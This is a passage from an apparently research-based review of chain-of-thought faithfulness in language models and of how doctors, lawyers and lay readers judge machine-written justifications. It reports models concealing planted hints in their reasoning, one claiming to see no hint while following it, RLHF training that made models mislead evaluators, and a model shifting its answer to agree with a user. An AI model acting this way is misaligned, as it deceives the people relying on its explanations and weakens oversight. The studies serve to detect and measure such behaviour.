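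This approach should work well for facts that experts can confirm, such as whether an image is an ultrasound scan or shows a fracture. It is less suitable where competent doctors would give different arguments. Some of the clinicians said they began with an intuition and then looked for supporting features, which differs from the order of the four steps. Developers who used such a test as a reward would be training models to reason like its experts, including where those experts were wrong or had overlooked a better argument.

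## Whether stated reasons match what produced the answer

Researchers test whether a rationale produced the answer it accompanies because expert grades do not show this. They change something, such as the question or the written reasoning, and see whether the answer changes too. Several such tests exist for language models, and they detect different faults, so a model can pass one and fail another.

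### Planting a hint

In one test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Miles Turpin and others introduced this method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The cues changed models' answers, but the models did not mention the cues in their chains of thought.

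In 2025, Yanda Chen and others tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning made a model follow hints more often, the model mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model followed a hint while writing that it saw none.

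Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own earlier reply, and a third to a stolen answer key. The hints changed the answer as intended in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought in each case acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall, 69.7 per cent did, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but their own supposed earlier reply only 35.5 per cent of the time.

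DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, almost twice the rate that Chen's group found. The wording of the hints and the definition of an acknowledgement may each explain part of the difference. Young also used a second method, which counted any chain of thought containing telltale phrases as an acknowledgement and sent only the rest to a panel of language models. For the professor hint, this method gave a rate of 97.3 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4 did the grading. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because graders can reasonably disagree about what counts as an admission. For example, a model might write that a professor favours B and then present B as the result of its own analysis.

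Users may see even less, because many products hide the chain of thought and show only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent and in neither in 11.8 per cent. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 visible answers contained them. The search was crude, since it counted ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern" for some hints, but a doctor who read only the final answers would miss most of these influences.

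In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the test confuses incomplete reasons with unfaithful ones, because a short text cannot list everything that affected a computation. They reproduced the usual result, with three small models leaving out the hint in at least 80 per cent of cases. They then replaced the chain of thought in those cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the text had affected those answers even though it left out the hint. The hint may have led the model to write arguments for the hinted answer, which then led it to give that answer.

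Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question. One model had an almost 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's formatting or metadata. This supports their distinction for some hints, but a doctor usually reads only one rationale. If System B's rationale leaves out the portable machine, the hospital misses the fault, whatever researchers call the omission.

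The hint test can show that a model's rationale omits an influence researchers already know about, but not that the rest of the rationale is faithful or that the model would mention a shortcut researchers did not insert.

### Cutting short or corrupting the reasoning

Other tests change the chain of thought but not the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the original text.

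In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the model's reasoning but left 24 in the question, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

The model did not always depend on its reasoning this much. In the table, the two scores are roughly the average share of changes to the text that altered the answer:

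| Questions | Cutting the text short | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether a model's written reasoning helps only by giving the model more computing time, or through information hidden in the exact wording. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, so neither explanation fitted the model they tested.

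The stated reasons may still be true if the answer survives these changes. A doctor may recognise shingles at a glance and then correctly write down the features of the rash that led to the diagnosis. Deleting the note would not change the diagnosis. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful, but readers have less reason to assume that it is.

Developers can make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning by having it answer parts of the question separately, much as Ought proposed. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), mistakes in the reasoning changed the final answer most often when the model had answered the parts separately.

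### Measuring which steps matter

With an open model, researchers can also examine the computation while the model writes. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used small trained programs called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal numbers partway through the chain of thought. It compared the probes with a second language model, which read only the text so far and reported whether the first had reached an answer. The tests covered DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on general exam questions and graduate-level science questions.

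On the exam questions, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, long before it appeared in the text. The researchers measured the difference in how the two methods gained accuracy as the reasoning went on, with 0 meaning that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the harder science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a gap remained even on the science questions. Stopping the models once a probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80 per cent on the exam questions, with similar accuracy.

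Boppana and colleagues call the extra text "performative". The experiment shows that the models could have answered sooner, but the text might still give the right reasons or serve as a check. Some of the text reflected changes inside the model. Passages where a model backtracked or announced a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probes' predictions also shifted sharply.

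Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step. They stopped a model just before a step and had it finish the problem 50 times, then did the same just after the step. The importance of step a after text s is

A(s, a) = P(original final answer | s and a) − P(original final answer | s)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have misplaced a point, then found a sign error. This step raised the probability of its final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. An earlier remark about checking for a mistake looked similar but had no effect.

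Steps that changed the probability by more than ten percentage points were rare, making up 1.8 per cent of the steps in one set of solutions. Language models were poor at finding them from the text. Du and colleagues trained several models to do so and examined the 0.5 per cent of steps that each ranked highest. In wrong solutions, 55 to 60 per cent of these steps had an effect this large, compared with only 8 to 16 per cent in correct solutions. The solutions came from small models working on mathematics, so the figures may differ for larger models or for medicine.

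A necessary step can also score zero if the score measures how much the step changes the probability of the final answer. When a capable model is certain to work out part of a logical formula, that probability is the same before and after it writes that part.

Du and colleagues also tested the effect of a hint on 100 moral disputes. The share of one small model's responses with at least one step that affected the answer fell from 58 per cent without the hint to 15 per cent with it. A chain of thought can therefore mention a hint, and so pass the hint test, even when none of its steps affect the answer.

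### Predicting what a model will do next

A hospital wants faithful reasons largely so that it can predict a system's advice about other patients. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this use directly. They gave a language model one case and another model's answer to it, then asked it to predict that model's answer to a similar case, with and without the stated reasons. The two cases differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. The researchers calculated

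gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If reasons raise prediction accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's gain was between 11 and 37 per cent. The gain averaged 42.8 per cent on a diabetes dataset but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas. Part of the shortfall arose because models answered inconsistently, which no explanation could have predicted.

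7.7 per cent of GPT-5.2's explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction, as did 6.4 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The average gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family, and from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent for the Claude 4.5 family. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some self-knowledge that outsiders lack. But most of the gain came from having a suitable argument for the answer, regardless of which model wrote it.

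In a related test, a model is asked to edit an input so that its own answer would change. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in how often the edit changed the answer. Lanham and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with larger models relying less on their written reasoning in most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned whether that trend held outside the one family of models they studied. Both trends could be real, since a larger model may be better at predicting its own answers and also need to write out fewer steps.

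### Deleting the facts that a medical model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, applied a deletion test to medicine in September 2026. They gave six language models 150 questions from a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. Each model chose an answer and listed the clinical concepts behind it, usually five. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their causal faithfulness score is

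CFS = (number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (number of cited concepts)

In the researchers' worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini correctly expects a low level of parathyroid hormone. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the jaw and palate findings or the mother's substance use did not. The researchers also counted two other concepts as causal, which made the score 3/5, or 0.60. These were DiGeorge syndrome, which is the model's diagnosis, and a lack of parathyroid hormone, which is almost the answer itself. Neither appears among the findings in the printed case summary, and the researchers do not explain what they removed.

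Across all 900 combinations of model and question, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3 per cent of the time. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. The last column of the table shows how often a model gave the same answer when the researchers asked the unchanged question ten times:

| Model | Score, correct answers | Score, incorrect answers | Same answer on repetition |
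|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.23 | 0.35 | 92% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.20 | 0.50 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 92% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 91% |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.21 | 0.36 | 96% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 73% |

Bolla and colleagues call this a correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts, then add plausible medical reasons.

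Chance could explain part of the pattern. The researchers do not report a control that repeated the deletion test without deleting anything. If answers varied as much in such a control as in the ten repetitions, OpenBioLLM-8B would have changed about 27 per cent of its answers anyway, which is close to its overall score of 0.28. GPT-4o-mini would have changed only about 8 per cent, compared with a score of 0.25, so chance cannot explain the whole pattern. But models tend to be less consistent on questions they get wrong, which would raise the scores of incorrect answers. The study did find higher scores where answers were less consistent.

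### When several facts are each enough

The score has a more basic problem, as a hypothetical case shows. A patient has typical symptoms of diabetes, and any one of three blood tests would confirm it: fasting glucose, glucose two hours after a sugary drink, or HbA1c, which reflects average glucose over recent months. A simple program reads all three results and diagnoses diabetes if at least one is high. All three are high, and the program cites them all.

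If a researcher deletes the fasting glucose, the other two results still lead to the diagnosis. Deleting either of the others instead has the same result, so the score is 0/3. Yet the program used all three results and nothing else, so its stated reasons are faithful. For a second patient, with only a high HbA1c, the program cites that one result. Deleting it changes the answer, so the score is 1/1. The program is equally faithful in both cases, but the scores differ because the first patient had more evidence.

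System A has the same problem. Suppose it advises admitting anyone with a CURB-65 score of at least 3. The 78-year-old woman scores 4, so removing any one of her four findings leaves her at 3 and the advice does not change. The explanation for a patient with exactly three findings would get a perfect causal faithfulness score, so explanations score lowest on this test when the case for the decision is strongest.

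This can produce the apparent paradox even if every stated reason is faithful. Imagine 100 questions, 80 with several sufficient findings and 20 with only one. A model always cites exactly what it used, so it scores 0 on the 80 and 1 on the 20. It answers 72 of the 80 and 10 of the 20 correctly. Its average score is

- 10/82, or about 0.12, for correct answers
- 10/18, or about 0.56, for incorrect answers.

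The clinical study does not establish that correct answers are less faithful. Scores were lower on the questions that most models answered correctly, and MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. This could be because the easy questions contained enough evidence to support the answer even after a term was deleted. The models may also have used shortcuts, as Bolla and colleagues suspect, but their test cannot distinguish a shortcut from plentiful evidence. They acknowledge that deleting a term can leave "redundant cues intact" and recommend deleting several concepts together.

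In the diabetes case, deleting all three blood test results would change the diagnosis and show that the program used at least one of them. Testing every combination of five concepts takes 31 deletions, compared with five for testing each concept alone. The Shapley formula behind SHAP averages over such combinations and would give each blood test a third of the credit. Researchers would also need to repeat the unchanged question and compare correct and incorrect answers on questions with similar amounts of evidence.

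Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted sentences from the reasoning of 16 models to test whether the answers depended on them. They call reasoning decorative when removing any one sentence rarely changes the answer. On 486 medical questions, removing one changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2 per cent of the time. When GPT-5.4 classified short reviews as positive or negative, the figure was 0.1 per cent.

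The paper's mathematical argument does not rule out redundancy, because its inequality sets an upper limit on the number of separate routes a model has to its answer, not a lower one. The inequality says that if a model has k routes, at most 1/k of the steps should change the answer when deleted. From this, the paper concludes that GPT-5.4 would need an absurd number of routes, at least 1,000. But the diabetes program scores zero with only three routes, and two would be enough to produce that score.

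High scores in their study also need checking. Deleting a sentence changed o4-mini's classification of the reviews 88.3 per cent of the time, and giving the model a single sentence alone led to the original answer only 1.6 per cent of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would match the original about half the time, so many of the altered prompts may have produced no usable answer.

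### Tasks that a model cannot do without reasoning

Several studies suggest that written reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it. Lanham's model relied most on its written reasoning in algebra, where reasoning improved its accuracy most. DeepSeek-R1's text and internal state changed together on graduate-level science but not on easier questions. Du and colleagues found that responses to hard competition problems almost always contained a step that mattered, while many responses to easier ones did not. They also cite 2025 work by Scott Emmons and others that reached a similar conclusion.

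Easy questions often contain more clues than a model needs, which could produce part of this pattern in deletion tests. Boppana and colleagues used probes and deleted nothing, so their result is stronger evidence that reasoning contributes more to the answer on hard questions. The pattern has exceptions, such as Lanham's model, which depended heavily on its written reasoning for logic problems although its accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

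Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. For example, a note about a portable X-ray machine might lead a model to write that a patient looks severely ill, and the model might then base its advice on that sentence. Removing the sentence would change the advice, but a reader would still not learn that the note had influenced it. For a hospital, written reasoning is therefore probably a better guide to hard cases than to routine ones, but not a complete guide to either.

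### Training models to give faithful reasons

Developers might improve faithfulness by rewarding it. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study by Han and others in which rewarding only correct answers during reinforcement learning reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) instead reward reasoning that helps another model predict what the trained model will do.

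One method, published in February, starts with pairs of related questions, such as the same question with and without a planted hint. A model answers both. A second model reads the first model's reasoning on one question and predicts its answer to the other. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state, for example, that the hint influenced it. Training then makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

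The researchers scored how well the second model could detect a hint's influence without raising false alarms. With GPT-OSS-120B, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. On one set, the second model detected 87 per cent of influenced answers, up from 12 per cent before training, with false alarms in fewer than 3 per cent of the other cases. The improvement carried over to kinds of hint not used in training, and accuracy usually changed by only one or two points. Telling models to be faithful, or explaining the test to them, helped much less.

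On ordinary pairs of questions, such as one about the most common item and another about the least common, predictions improved by only about two percentage points. On two of the four sets, the improvement came from more consistent answers instead of better reasoning. Training with hints that favoured an answer also helped little when hints argued against one, and the score for another model, Qwen3-235B, rose only from 53 to 57 on those hints. The method seems to have taught models to report certain kinds of influence rather than to describe their reasoning in general.

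The training also doesn't stop a model from following a bad hint. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to have eaten their husband's last doughnut, and suggested that it wasn't. After training, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that most people would consider this wrong, but that it would adjust its answer to agree with the user. The answer was no better than before training, but a reader could now see why the model gave it.

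### What unfaithful reasons imply for the four views

An unfaithful rationale does not make an answer wrong, so people who think tested accuracy is enough can accept all these results. But the hint experiments should still worry them, because the hints in Young's study switched 20 to 45 per cent of answers to a chosen wrong option, depending on the model. That is a failure of robustness whether or not the hint appears in the rationale. A hospital should also look for shortcuts by changing the inputs, because a rationale that doesn't mention a shortcut is weak evidence that there is none.

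A rationale that had no effect on the answer can still justify it, as in Alice's case, and so can satisfy people who want good reasons. Its unfaithfulness matters if the hospital treats sound reasons as a sign that the system reached its decision properly, or expects the system to apply the same reasons to the next patient.

The results most weaken the case for accepting a language model's own account as proof of how it reached a decision. None of the models in these studies gave reliably complete accounts. But a hospital can require faithful reasons without relying on such accounts. It can use a points score that staff can recalculate, or test directly whether the advice changes when a relevant fact changes. The reasons current language models give may still help with predictions, as Mayne and colleagues found, if the hospital checks them on its own cases.

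Under Buijsman's rule, a doctor can use a medical argument from an unfaithful rationale after checking it and taking responsibility for it, but should not tell the patient that the argument is why the system recommended the treatment. This difference matters legally for automated decisions in the European Union, where the court in the Dun & Bradstreet case required an account of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. A lender that passed on a language model's rationale could give an applicant a sensible reason for a refusal and still fail to provide that account.

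## How well people tell good justifications from bad ones

Having a doctor check a machine's arguments before using them protects patients only if the doctor rejects the bad ones. The philosophers who presented Dave's case expect people to be fairly good at finding errors in someone else's reasoning. Researchers have tested whether people are also good at finding errors in the reasons machines give, first with simple classifiers and later with language models.

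### Early experiments

In early studies, people seemed to make better decisions when a system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that the systems in these studies were much more accurate than the people (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020). In one study, participants judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive scored 51 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the system's help, but the system alone scored 87 per cent. Participants would have done better by copying all its answers, so their improvement doesn't show that they could recognise its mistakes.

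Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. One group saw the system's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which highlighted phrases in the reviews or gave a short argument for the logic questions. About 100 people completed the task in each group.

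On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent when they saw the system's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. When the system was wrong, people who saw explanations did worse on the beer reviews and logic questions than people who saw only the answer and confidence. They did better on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the system's mistakes there without help.

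The logic questions came close to testing Justifiable AI, the design in which a second model argues for whatever the first one recommends. One of the researchers wrote an argument for each possible answer, right or wrong, in the same concise style. Participants read the argument for the answer the system had chosen, and it helped them no more than a confidence score did.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

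*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person verify the answer. Its main example is a program that reports whether a maze has a way through. A person who sees only "yes" has to trust the program or solve the maze. If the program also draws the path, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld list 29 earlier tests of explanations. They judge that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. This also happened in three of the other 24 tests, but in those three a confidence score without an explanation was enough to produce the improvement. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

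They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to this use of explanations, though they accept that it matters for finding faults in a system. They also point out that verification may work in only one direction, because a decision can be right even when its justification is wrong. If a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, the maze may still have another way out. Similarly, a doctor can see from the 78-year-old woman's chart that System B's claim of low blood pressure is false, but the patient may still need a hospital bed.

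In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five maze experiments with 731 people to find out when they check a system's answers. They measured overreliance, the share of the system's wrong answers that people accept. Explaining an answer by drawing the system's path through the maze made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, because following a line took far less effort than searching for the exit.

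The form of the explanation mattered too. Participants who got the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right", accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the line, and about as many as those who got no explanation. People also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Most written medical rationales resemble the list of directions, because a doctor has to compare each claim with the record.

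### What readers do with a language model's reasons

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional language model and then gave their own. Half of the model's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether the answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

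When answers had no sources, adding an explanation raised participants' acceptance of right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent and of wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. Adding links but no explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Acceptance rates were high overall partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

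Some explanations contradicted themselves, as in the Brazil example, where the population figures in the text did not support the answer. People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. Only three explanations had this flaw, and the researchers did not assign it at random.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several forms of reasoning. Their participants had finished high school but could rarely solve the problems, which came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each group:

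| What the reader saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, chains of thought raised acceptance whether or not the answer was correct, but in these figures acceptance rose only for right answers. The argument for the answer raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest with arguments on both sides, but each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

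Another experiment supports giving readers more than one side. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content had to choose the legal provision it broke. When the system was wrong, they chose correctly in 46 per cent of 150 trials with conventional explanations, and in 74 per cent of another 150 with "evaluative" help, which sets out evidence for and against the options.

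### Doctors and lawyers as readers

Professional knowledge should make bad reasons easier to spot. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked alone, while the others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, as the first of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or at the end of a step-by-step argument.

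The researchers also recorded whether GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were correct. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice:

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Brief answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
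| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

In the step-by-step group, radiologists followed correct diagnoses about as often when the argument was wrong as when it was right. They may have recognised the disease themselves and ignored the argument. Either way, a hospital could not have used their agreement as a sign that the reasoning was sound.

Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step arguments were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a brief answer. Spitzer and colleagues think the arguments helped radiologists judge when to trust GPT-4. But GPT-4 was also right about more patients when it gave step-by-step arguments (16 of 20) than when it gave brief answers (15 of 20). Among patients for whom GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the step-by-step arguments had no significant effect. The 30.4 per cent figure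 also comes from only four patients.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied justifications with sources that readers could look up. It used CORA, a system built for the study that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They read CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

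On average, the physicians' ratings were a useful sign of whether an answer was correct. CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions for which most raters found a supporting source, and on 65.8 per cent of the others. But a source that seemed to support a wrong answer could mislead physicians. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians who thought a source supported CORA's answer abandoned their own in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who found no support.

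These numbers are small, and the experiment cannot show that the sources caused the switches. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. But there is similar evidence about other kinds of explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and others in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

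Lawyers can check more easily, by looking up a cited case, but as in the mazes, a check helps only if the reader makes it. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) counts more than 1,500 court cases involving AI hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Some of these filings came from people without a lawyer. Williams objects that courts now order lawyers to review AI-assisted documents carefully but have no evidence on how often the tools fail or how easily a reader can detect the failures.

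### Why fluent reasons mislead

When a person gives a long, confident and orderly argument, it is some evidence of knowledge, because someone who doesn't understand a subject usually struggles to produce one. A language model can write such an argument for almost any answer, so its length, confidence and order are much weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favoured longer and more detailed explanations, and found some explanations compelling even though they had little content. Superficial features influenced people most when they had little time or knowledge. Palod and colleagues suspect that chains of thought are convincing because they contain phrases people often use when solving a problem.

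Kim's participants gave justifications without sources almost the same average rating whether the answer was right (5.52 on a scale from 1 to 7) or wrong (5.51). A hospital that scored systems by the quality of their explanations, as Groth and colleagues propose, would learn nothing about accuracy from such ratings.

Explanations can also increase confidence more than understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. The gain in accuracy was about 5 per cent of the possible improvement, much less than Mayne and colleagues found when language models made the predictions on other tasks.

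The radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses far more often when it gave a list of five diagnoses than when it gave a step-by-step argument. Length alone cannot explain the difference, because the lists averaged 209 words and the arguments 189. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of other possibilities.

Training can make wrong answers more convincing. Developers often train language models to give the kinds of answer people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this with small models, without asking them to mislead anyone. On questions about a long text, the training hardly changed how often the answers were right, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41 to 65 per cent in one version of the experiment and from 47 to 70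 per cent in another. The evaluators had only three minutes per question and might have caught more errors with more time.

The same concern applies to persuasion more generally. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, who train to argue for whichever side they are given. A test of persuasion measures how far an argument moves people's opinions, not whether the argument is sound or moves them towards the truth.

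In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how much false reasons persuade people. They had 1,192 people rate 20 headlines or trivia statements before and after reading feedback from GPT-3. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, but they were less persuasive when they did not logically support the verdict.

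The result is weaker because the researchers classified as deceptive a true explanation, that an aeroplane's "black box" is painted bright orange. If they misclassified other items, some participants were right to believe the "deceptive" explanations. The finding about logic is easier to trust because it fits with Kim's finding about contradictions. Readers seem to catch some flaws visible in the text itself, but they have to check other sources to notice an invented blood pressure or a missing allergy.

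### Agreement between expert graders

Even if a hospital gives experts enough time to judge rationales, they may grade the same one differently. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians independently graded GPT-4o's explanations of 40 heart recordings. The first graded 5 per cent as correct, 40 per cent as partially correct and 55 per cent as completely incorrect. The second clinician's figures were 5, 37.5 and 57.5 per cent. They agreed on 35 of the 40 explanations, or 87.5 per cent.

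Some of this agreement would occur even if both clinicians handed out their grades at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The chance that both would give the same grade at random is

pₑ = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.375 + 0.55 × 0.575 ≈ 0.47

so kappa is (0.875 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 0.76. The clinicians achieved about three quarters of the agreement that chance left open. This is better than the 0.47 that Jin and colleagues found for GPT-4V's image descriptions.

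Kappa can be low even when graders nearly always agree. Suppose two graders each pass 95 of 100 rationales and agree on 92. They would agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Each grader rejected five rationales, but they rejected only one in common. A hospital that uses graders to catch rare bad rationales should therefore look at which ones they reject rather than rely on the overall agreement rate.

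A published kappa may also be wrong. The same two clinicians agreed on 34 of 37 explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the study reports a kappa of 0.67. Using their final grades, the formula above gives about 0.86. Even a correct, high kappa shows only that graders are consistent, since both may miss the same error.

### How readers compare with the 3.6 per cent limit

In the example of the two systems, the reader could accept 90 per cent of the less accurate system's right arguments but only about 3.6 per cent of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 25 to 1. The experiments allow a rough comparison:

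| Readers and reasons | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim: online participants, explanation without sources | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.9 |
| Palod: high-school graduates, argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Palod: high-school graduates, arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |
| Chanda: physicians who first disagreed with CORA | 64.3% | 35.4% | 1.8 |
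| Spitzer: radiologists, step-by-step argument | 91–94% | 30.4% | About 3 |

Even the radiologists accepted wrong answers more than eight times as often as the limit allows. Chanda's physicians came closer when they found no supporting source, abandoning a right answer in only 8 per cent of cases. But in that situation they adopted only 34 per cent of CORA's right answers, so the ratio of the two rates was still about 4.

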